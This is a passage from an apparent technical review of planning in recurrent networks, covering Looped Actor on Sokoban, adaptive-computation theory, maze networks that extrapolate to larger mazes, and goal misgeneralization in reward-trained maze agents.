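The researchers compared Looped Actor, which has about 0.5 million parameters, with a single-pass network that applies the same block once and a network that stacks 16 separate copies of the block, for about 8 million parameters. After 100 million steps on Boxoban, Looped Actor's success rate was roughly twice that of the 16-copy network, and the single-pass network had hardly learned anything.

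The large network could give every copy the same weights, so it should be able to compute much the same thing as Looped Actor. The difference therefore probably comes from which weights training produces. When weights are shared, an improvement to one step of a repeated procedure improves every step at once, whereas separate copies each have to learn their step independently. This gives some support to the idea that forcing a network to be compact favours a general procedure. But the 16-copy network may just need longer training, as large feedforward networks did in the experiments of Guez and colleagues.

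Sharing mattered much less on 20 robot-manipulation tasks, where Looped Actor averaged 69.7% and the 16-copy network 68.5%. The advantage was large only in Boxoban and Rush Hour (a sliding-vehicle puzzle), where most moves depend on later ones.

Looped Actor also beat a version of DRC(3,3) without memory across moves. Rusch and colleagues removed that memory because Looped Actor has none, which makes sense for comparing computation within a move. But the result doesn't show that Looped Actor is better than a normal DRC(3,3), which can continue planning across moves.

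To look for plans, the researchers computed optimal solutions to 50,000 levels and trained probes to predict the pushes in them. There are four boxes and four directions, so each probe chose among 16 answers:

| Push in the solution | Before looping | After 1 loop | After 16 loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Sixteenth | 0.16 | 0.27 | 0.30 |

Random guessing would score 0.06, but a stricter baseline for the next push is guessing among the pushes that aren't blocked, which would score 0.42. The result after one loop may therefore mostly show that the network detects which pushes are possible. The rise to 0.75 is more convincing. For the fourth push, accuracy rose from 0.30 to 0.45. Looping seems to refine the next few decisions but add very little to a rough representation of the distant ones.

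The probe results for DRC(3,3) and Looped Actor are hard to compare directly. DRC(3,3) appears to plan much further ahead, since probes correctly predicted over 90% of its box moves 50 steps ahead, but those probes only had to predict a direction for each square. The probes for Looped Actor had to identify the box and its place in the sequence. They also had to match an optimal solution, which may not be the one the agent would have followed. A network could represent nearly every direction correctly and still score badly on this test if it had not yet determined the order of the moves. Both results are consistent with networks that form routes early and determine the order later.

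Rusch and colleagues didn't edit the decoded pushes, so their probes can't show whether the agent uses them. On levels that the agent solves, the number of loops rises with the number of pushes remaining, which separately suggests that the computation depends on how much of the solution lies ahead.

### When adaptive computation saves time

Rusch and colleagues also proved a theorem about agents that can vary their computation. Like the theorems of Ghugare and colleagues, it treats policies as programs of limited length. Each episode is one decision about a string of $n+1$ bits. If the first bit is 0, the right answer is always 0. If the first bit is 1, the rest of the string may contain the text of a program, and the right answer is the opposite of what that program would output on this string within $n^2$ steps.

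An adaptive policy reads the first bit and stops early on the easy strings. A fixed-runtime policy spends equally long on every string of the same length. If it always finished within $n^2$ steps, it would give the wrong answer on the hard string that contains its own text. To be optimal, it must therefore spend more than $n^2$ steps on every string, including the easy ones. For large enough $n$, the theorem guarantees that

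$$\frac{\text{average steps of any optimal fixed-runtime policy}}{\text{average steps of the adaptive policy}} \ge \frac{n^2}{cn+1}$$

where $c$ is a constant. If $c$ were 10 and $n$ were 10,000, the adaptive policy would be about 1,000 times cheaper on average. Both policies always choose correctly, so the advantage is only in the amount of computation.

The saving depends on hard strings being rare, and the proof makes them rare enough to add at most one step to the adaptive policy's average. If half the strings were hard, the adaptive policy would also spend a long time on half of its decisions, and most of its advantage would disappear. Rusch and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem doesn't show that training will find such a policy.

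In practice, the reduction in computation was smaller but useful. On Boxoban, Looped Actor did substantially worse with a fixed 4 or 8 loops than with an adaptive number, but a fixed 16 loops did as well as the adaptive version. The adaptive version usually stopped earlier and ran over 60% faster than the 16-loop version.

DRC(3,3) always runs three ticks per move, so it can only get more time to compute by walking or pacing. An agent with both memory and adaptive loops would help test whether pacing happens because the agent needs that time. If so, the new agent should pace much less, because it could loop for as long as it needs before moving.

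## Mazes and extrapolation to larger problems

DRC(3,3) learned Sokoban from reward alone, but most maze networks that benefit from running longer learned from solved examples. Each example pairs a picture of a maze with a picture of its solution, and training adjusts the weights until the network's output matches the solution. A network trained this way doesn't have to explore, and it gets a correction for every square of the route. It also has to output the whole route, so finding a route in its activations is expected, whereas DRC(3,3) only had to choose its next move.

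These networks therefore can't show that reward produces planning. They are still useful because mazes are simple enough that we know what a correct procedure would do, and researchers can vary a maze's size and structure separately.

### Running longer on larger mazes

Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues (2021), in *Can You Learn an Algorithm?*, trained recurrent convolutional networks on 9×9 mazes and tested them on 13×13 mazes. These sizes include the walls, so a 9×9 maze is a 5×5 grid of cells with passages between some of them. The network applies one block of layers repeatedly, so it can run for more iterations than it did in training. The extra iterations helped it solve the larger mazes.

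Bansal, Emam and colleagues (2022), in *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks*, found that the older design's accuracy on 13×13 mazes peaked after about 40 iterations and then fell sharply. They called this problem overthinking and made two changes to prevent it.

One change was to feed the maze back in at every iteration:

$$\phi_n = r(\phi_{n-1}, x)$$

Here $x$ is the picture of the maze, $\phi_n$ is the network's internal state after $n$ iterations, and $r$ is the repeated block. In the older design, the network received the maze only at the start, so any error in its state could permanently corrupt its record of the walls. DRC(3,3) is already protected against this because it receives the encoded picture at every tick.

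The other change was progressive training. The researchers ran the network for a random number of iterations, treated the result as a new starting point, and trained the network to reach the solution after a random number of further iterations. They backpropagated only through the later iterations. The network therefore couldn't rely on the iteration count and had to learn steps that help at any stage.

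The table gives the best accuracy of each design at any number of iterations. An answer counts only if every pixel is right.

| Network, trained on 9×9 mazes | 13×13 | 59×59 |
|---|---|---|
| Feedforward | 38.2% | 0% |
| Recurrent | 85.6% | 0% |
| Recurrent, progressive training | 86.1% | 0% |
| Recurrent, maze re-fed | 99.9% | 82.7% |
| Recurrent, both changes | 99.9% | 97.3% |

All five designs solved more than 99.7% of new 9×9 mazes, so an ordinary test on unseen levels wouldn't have distinguished them. They also trained on the same kind of mazes, so the variety of the training set can't explain why only some extrapolated. Repeated weights and constant access to the maze enabled extrapolation.

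With both changes, a network also solved 74 of 100 mazes at 201×201. In another 20 it got a single pixel wrong, and it never got more than seven of the 166,464 pixels wrong. It solved an 801×801 maze in 20,000 iterations, or about 100,000 layers of computation.

Extrapolation can still stop abruptly. In a preliminary experiment, Bansal and colleagues weighted the training loss more heavily at later iterations to penalize slow solutions. The resulting networks solved 93.8% of 33×33 mazes but none of the 59×59 mazes.

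The researchers then disrupted the computation to see what kept it working toward the correct solution. After 50 iterations on one maze, they replaced the network's internal state with its state from a different maze. Networks that kept receiving the original maze as input recovered and solved it 97% to 100% of the time, while the others never did. When the researchers moved the exit two steps closer to the start, the networks that kept receiving the maze corrected their answers within a few iterations.

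DRC(3,3) shows at most mild overthinking, since its success rate declines only slightly after long pauses. It trained on episodes of up to about 120 moves, so it had to act sensibly after anywhere from three to about 360 ticks. This may have had an effect similar to progressive training.

Tran, Phung and colleagues (2026) point out in *DART* that even with progressive training, small networks can overthink unless their designers limit how strongly each iteration can amplify changes in the state. Instead of imposing this limit, they changed the training target by adding noise around each correct solution. They trained a second network, a critic, to tell these softened solutions from the first network's answers. The first network then learned to produce answers that the critic scored highly, which made its accuracy on mazes higher and steadier across iterations.

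### Filling dead ends by hand

A network that solves mazes hundreds of squares wide may seem to be comparing routes, but if the mazes have no loops, the dead-end rule described earlier would be enough. Each tick closes every open square with just one open neighbour, except the start and the exit. Here is a small maze, with each square marked by the tick on which it closes:

| | A | B | C | D | E |
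|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | start | route | route | wall | tick 1 |
| **2** | wall | wall | route | wall | tick 2 |
| **3** | tick 4 | tick 5 | route | route | route |
| **4** | tick 3 | wall | wall | wall | route |
| **5** | tick 2 | tick 1 | wall | exit | route |

At the start, E1 and B5 are the only dead ends, so they close on the first tick. This turns E2 and A5 into dead ends, which close on the second. The right branch is then gone, while the longer left branch keeps shrinking until B3 closes on tick 5. C3 stays open because it has open neighbours at C2 and D3. Nothing closes on tick 6, and the remaining open squares form the route.

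The rule uses only local information and doesn't involve comparing routes. Larger mazes usually have longer dead ends, so they need more ticks. The order in which squares close doesn't affect the answer, so a network could apply the rule a little unevenly and still get the right result.

Opening the wall at C5 connects the left branch to the exit, giving one route of 9 steps and another of 11. The rule still closes E1 and E2, then stops because every remaining square either is the start or exit or has at least two open neighbours. Both routes stay open, and the rule cannot identify the shorter one. It would also leave any closed ring of corridor in place, even one that leads nowhere.

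*A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends* reports that a retrained copy of Bansal and colleagues' network seems to carry out this procedure. Plots of the network's output over 40 iterations on a 33×33 maze show positive values spreading from the start and exit, and negative values spreading from the dead ends. At each junction, the spreading stopped until only one branch remained undecided. *Understanding mesa optimization using toy models* gives the same account of such networks and calls the procedure "back-filling".

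The spread of negative values resembles how the Sokoban network erases a blocked route, starting at its far end. However, the maze network doesn't need a mechanism like the Sokoban network's competition between two workable routes, because a maze without loops has only one workable route.

### Mazes with loops and different starts

Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues (2024), in *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks*, tested how far the learned procedure generalizes when mazes change in ways other than size. They used DT-Net, one of Bansal and colleagues' networks, and PI-Net, an implicit network by Anil and colleagues. An implicit network's answer comes from a state that one more iteration would leave unchanged. Both networks were trained on 50,000 loop-free 9×9 mazes in which the start was always a dead end.

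With 3,000 iterations, DT-Net solved every test maze up to 99×99 as long as the mazes were otherwise like those in training. PI-Net did well up to about 59×59. But when the start could have more than one open neighbour, accuracy on 9×9 mazes fell from 100% to 72% for DT-Net and to 94% for PI-Net. The networks failed more often when the start had more open neighbours, and extra iterations didn't help. Many of the errors were at or next to the start.

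Loops reduced DT-Net's accuracy much more, and it dropped rapidly as the researchers opened more walls. The network's output stopped changing after 30 iterations and often still included whole loops, as happens with dead-end filling.

Knutson and colleagues then compared the networks with a dead-end-filling program on 143,000 mazes of different sizes, with and without loops. DT-Net produced the same output as the program 98.8% of the time. Agreement on loop-free mazes is weak evidence that DT-Net fills dead ends, because any correct solver gives the same answer on them. The better evidence is that DT-Net made the same mistakes as the program on mazes with loops. PI-Net's answers looked similar to the program's but often had pieces missing.

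The results with different starts show that DT-Net hasn't learned exactly dead-end filling. If the start in the small maze were at C3, which has three open neighbours, dead-end filling would still work, because it would also close the corridor from A1 to C2. DT-Net may have learned something specific to dead-end starts, since it saw no others during training. The state-swapping experiment shows another difference. After a swap, some squares on the correct route would already be closed, and dead-end filling couldn't reopen them because it can only close squares. Networks of this type recover, so they must be able to reopen squares.

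These results suggest that a network can learn a procedure that works on mazes of almost any size but relies on properties shared by every training maze. Knutson and colleagues wonder whether such networks learn the simplest algorithm that fits their training data. That would explain why training only on 9×9 mazes was enough to solve 99×99 mazes, but training on thousands of different loop-free mazes did not prepare the network for loops.

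### Training on more varied mazes

To see whether more variety would produce a better algorithm, Knutson and colleagues trained new networks on 9×9 mazes with some loops, which they made by opening each remaining wall with a small probability they call percolation. A 9×9 maze without loops has 16 walls that could open between neighbouring cells, so a percolation of 0.01 puts at least one loop in about 15% of mazes.

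This small change greatly increased overall accuracy, especially for networks of DT-Net's design. But as percolation in training increased, the networks became worse at extrapolating to larger mazes. Their mistakes were also less consistent, and the researchers couldn't match them to any known algorithm.

This experiment varies the content of the training set and tests whether the learned procedure changes, which nobody has done for plans in Sokoban. The results support the idea that training on mazes where a simple rule fails makes a network less likely to use that rule, but not the further claim that the network then learns a more general procedure.

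The reason may be that a good procedure for loops is harder to learn. A wave could spread from the start by one square per tick, with each square recording which neighbour reached it first. In the small maze with C5 open, the wave would reach the exit through E5 after 9 ticks, before the longer branch connected, and the records would lead back along the shorter route. This rule is also local, but it depends on timing. If the wave moved slightly faster in some corridors than in others, it could reach the exit first by a longer route, and such timing errors would build up over hundreds of ticks. DRC(3,3) chooses between routes in a similar way and sometimes picks a longer route with a long straight run.

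Knutson and colleagues also compared recurrent, implicit and feedforward designs on the varied mazes. The recurrent and implicit designs, which are both iterative, generalized about equally well, so the researchers infer that the diversity of the training data matters more than the choice of model. That conclusion doesn't extend to every architecture, since Bansal and colleagues' feedforward network failed on all 59×59 mazes after training on the same data as the networks that succeeded.

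### Whether the computation has to settle

Bansal and colleagues thought their networks avoided overthinking by converging to a fixed point, a state that further iterations leave unchanged. Knutson and colleagues followed the internal states past 3,000 iterations and found that DT-Net usually alternates between two states forever. It did so on 79 of 100 mazes at 9×9 and on at least 88 at every larger size up to 59×59. On some mazes, it moved back and forth between two loops of states. Its answers were still correct because the output layers turn all of these states into the same picture.

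PI-Net always reached a fixed point but was less accurate than DT-Net on large mazes. Reaching a fixed point is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a correct answer. A program that waits for the internal state to stop changing would usually never stop DT-Net.

Several recent models nonetheless use fixed points by design. Rusch and colleagues describe a family of attractor-based models, which apply a transformer block repeatedly to move towards a state that represents the solution. One of these, the Fixed-Point Reasoning Model, stops when its internal state settles. Looped Actor adapts this model to reinforcement learning but stops once its action probabilities settle, so in principle it could stop even if its internal state kept alternating.

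### Newer recurrent models

In 2025, Wang and colleagues introduced the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), a transformer with 27 million parameters and two internal states. The low-level state updates several times before each update of the high-level state. They reported that HRM solved 74.5% of difficult 30×30 mazes. The Tiny Recursive Model, which Jolicoeur-Martineau published later that year, keeps the two states but updates both with one much smaller block, and it solved 85.3%. Both models learned from solved mazes of the same size as the test mazes, so these scores don't measure extrapolation to larger ones.

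Rodrigues and Kang (2026), in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, found that HRM's route through these mazes mostly settled after the first high-level update, even though the model can run for 16 rounds. On Sudoku, by contrast, its answers kept improving over many rounds. HRM is a transformer, so it doesn't have to pass a signal along a corridor one step at a time. Its success on mazes is therefore weak evidence that it extends a route gradually.

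Rodrigues and Kang also edited the two states. Setting the high-level state to zero at every step reduced the share of valid paths by 32.5 percentage points, compared with 8.5 for the low-level state. But replacing the low-level state with one from a different maze destroyed 43% to 56% of valid paths from the fourth step onward, while replacing the high-level state had little effect until the end. One explanation is that the network can rebuild a blank low-level state from the maze, but a wrong one causes errors.

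Linear probes could decode from HRM's activations whether a path was valid and whether it connected the start to the exit, with about 90% accuracy by the final step. However, when Rodrigues and Kang removed the directions that the probes used, performance fell no more than when they removed random directions. In DRC(3,3), by contrast, edits along probe directions rerouted boxes much more often than random edits did. Rodrigues and Kang conclude that HRM's computation is spread widely across its activations. Alternatively, HRM may keep several copies of the information, and the edits may have removed only one.

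HRM can also fail on problems that are easier than those in training. Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, gave it Sudoku puzzles with only one row or one square missing. The model kept the correct answer only about 75% of the time and sometimes never found it. On hard puzzles, its error often stayed flat for many rounds and then suddenly dropped to zero, which Ren and Liu interpret as guessing. Widening the range of difficulty in training by adding simplified copies of the puzzles fixed the failures on easy ones and raised accuracy on hard ones from 55.0% to 59.9%.

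In *Continuous Thought Machines*, Darlow, Regan and colleagues (2025) tried to rule out local solutions such as dead-end filling by making their network output a list of up to 100 moves instead of colouring in the route. The network also had no information about the position of each part of the picture. It runs for 75 internal ticks, attending to some parts of the maze more than others on each one.

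In a network trained on 39×39 mazes, attention moved along the route from the start towards the exit. When the route was longer than 100 steps and the researchers doubled the number of ticks, attention kept following it past the last move the network could output. An LSTM trained on the same task began to fail after about 20 steps.

Darlow and colleagues see this as evidence that the network has learned a general procedure and uses an internal model of the maze. The attention pattern suggests that the network traces the route step by step. But it doesn't show how the network picks the right branch at a junction, because the convolutional layers that first process the picture might already have marked some dead ends. Redirecting the attention partway along the route would be a better test.

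To solve 99×99 mazes, the researchers ran the network repeatedly, each time moving the start to where its last list of moves had ended. Accuracy was nearly perfect on long routes in 39×39 mazes but declined in the larger ones. The network only had to choose a good next stretch on each run, whereas in Bansal and colleagues' extrapolation experiments, a single longer run produced the whole route.

### Maze agents trained by reward

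Agents that learn mazes from reward are closer to the Sokoban networks, but researchers have rarely tested whether they extrapolate. Guez and colleagues trained agents in a 32×32 gridworld with a new random layout in every episode. A plain convolutional network learned more slowly than DRC(3,3) or the value iteration network, solving only 3% of levels after a million steps and 90% after ten million. Repeated computation therefore seems to speed up learning. But Guez and colleagues tested extra thinking time in Sokoban, not in this task, so these scores don't show whether the agent would keep improving its route if given more time before acting.

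In 2022, Langosco and colleagues trained agents on the maze game from Procgen, in which a mouse earns a reward for reaching a piece of cheese. During training, the cheese was always in the upper right corner. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agents still found their way through new mazes but often went to the corner instead of to the cheese. The researchers called this goal misgeneralization, meaning that an agent's skill carries over to new situations but the agent pursues a different goal from the intended one.

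Knutson and colleagues suggest that goal misgeneralization may also explain why maze networks fail on loops. The comparison is reasonable if we describe DT-Net's learned goal as "keep every square that isn't in a dead end", which it achieves quite well. But we could equally say that it has the right goal and an inadequate method. The mouse is a clearer case of goal misgeneralization because it can reach the cheese but goes somewhere else.

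In 2023, Mini and colleagues looked inside a similar agent, a feedforward network that had trained with the cheese in a small region at the upper right. They found that it had more than one goal and that the situation affected which one it followed. Eleven channels partway through the network tracked the cheese's location. The researchers could partly steer the mouse by editing these channels, including to squares with no cheese.

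This resembles the test proposed earlier for the Sokoban network, in which an edit would make an empty square register as a target. In the maze agent, the marked location works somewhat like a replaceable goal for the rest of the network. But editing it only partly controlled the agent, and the researchers didn't show that the agent represents a route to the goal before it moves. The agent learned to navigate by training on varied mazes, but it couldn't learn from them to prefer the cheese to the corner, because the two were always in nearly the same place.

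In 2024, Jensen and colleagues described a recurrent agent that simulates routes. On each turn, it can move through a small maze or perform a rollout, an imagined sequence of moves chosen by its own policy. A rollout uses up some of the limited time in the episode, and the network receives its result as an input. The agent was more likely to take the first move it had imagined after a rollout that reached the goal, and less likely to after one that didn't.

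The agent learned from reward when to pause for a rollout, and it paused more often in situations where people doing the same task also took longer to move. This supports the idea that reward can teach a recurrent network when extra computation is worth the delay, as the Sokoban agent's pacing also suggests. It is much weaker evidence about where planning comes from, because Jensen and colleagues built in the option to perform rollouts and trained the agent to predict its surroundings, two aids that DRC(3,3) did not have.
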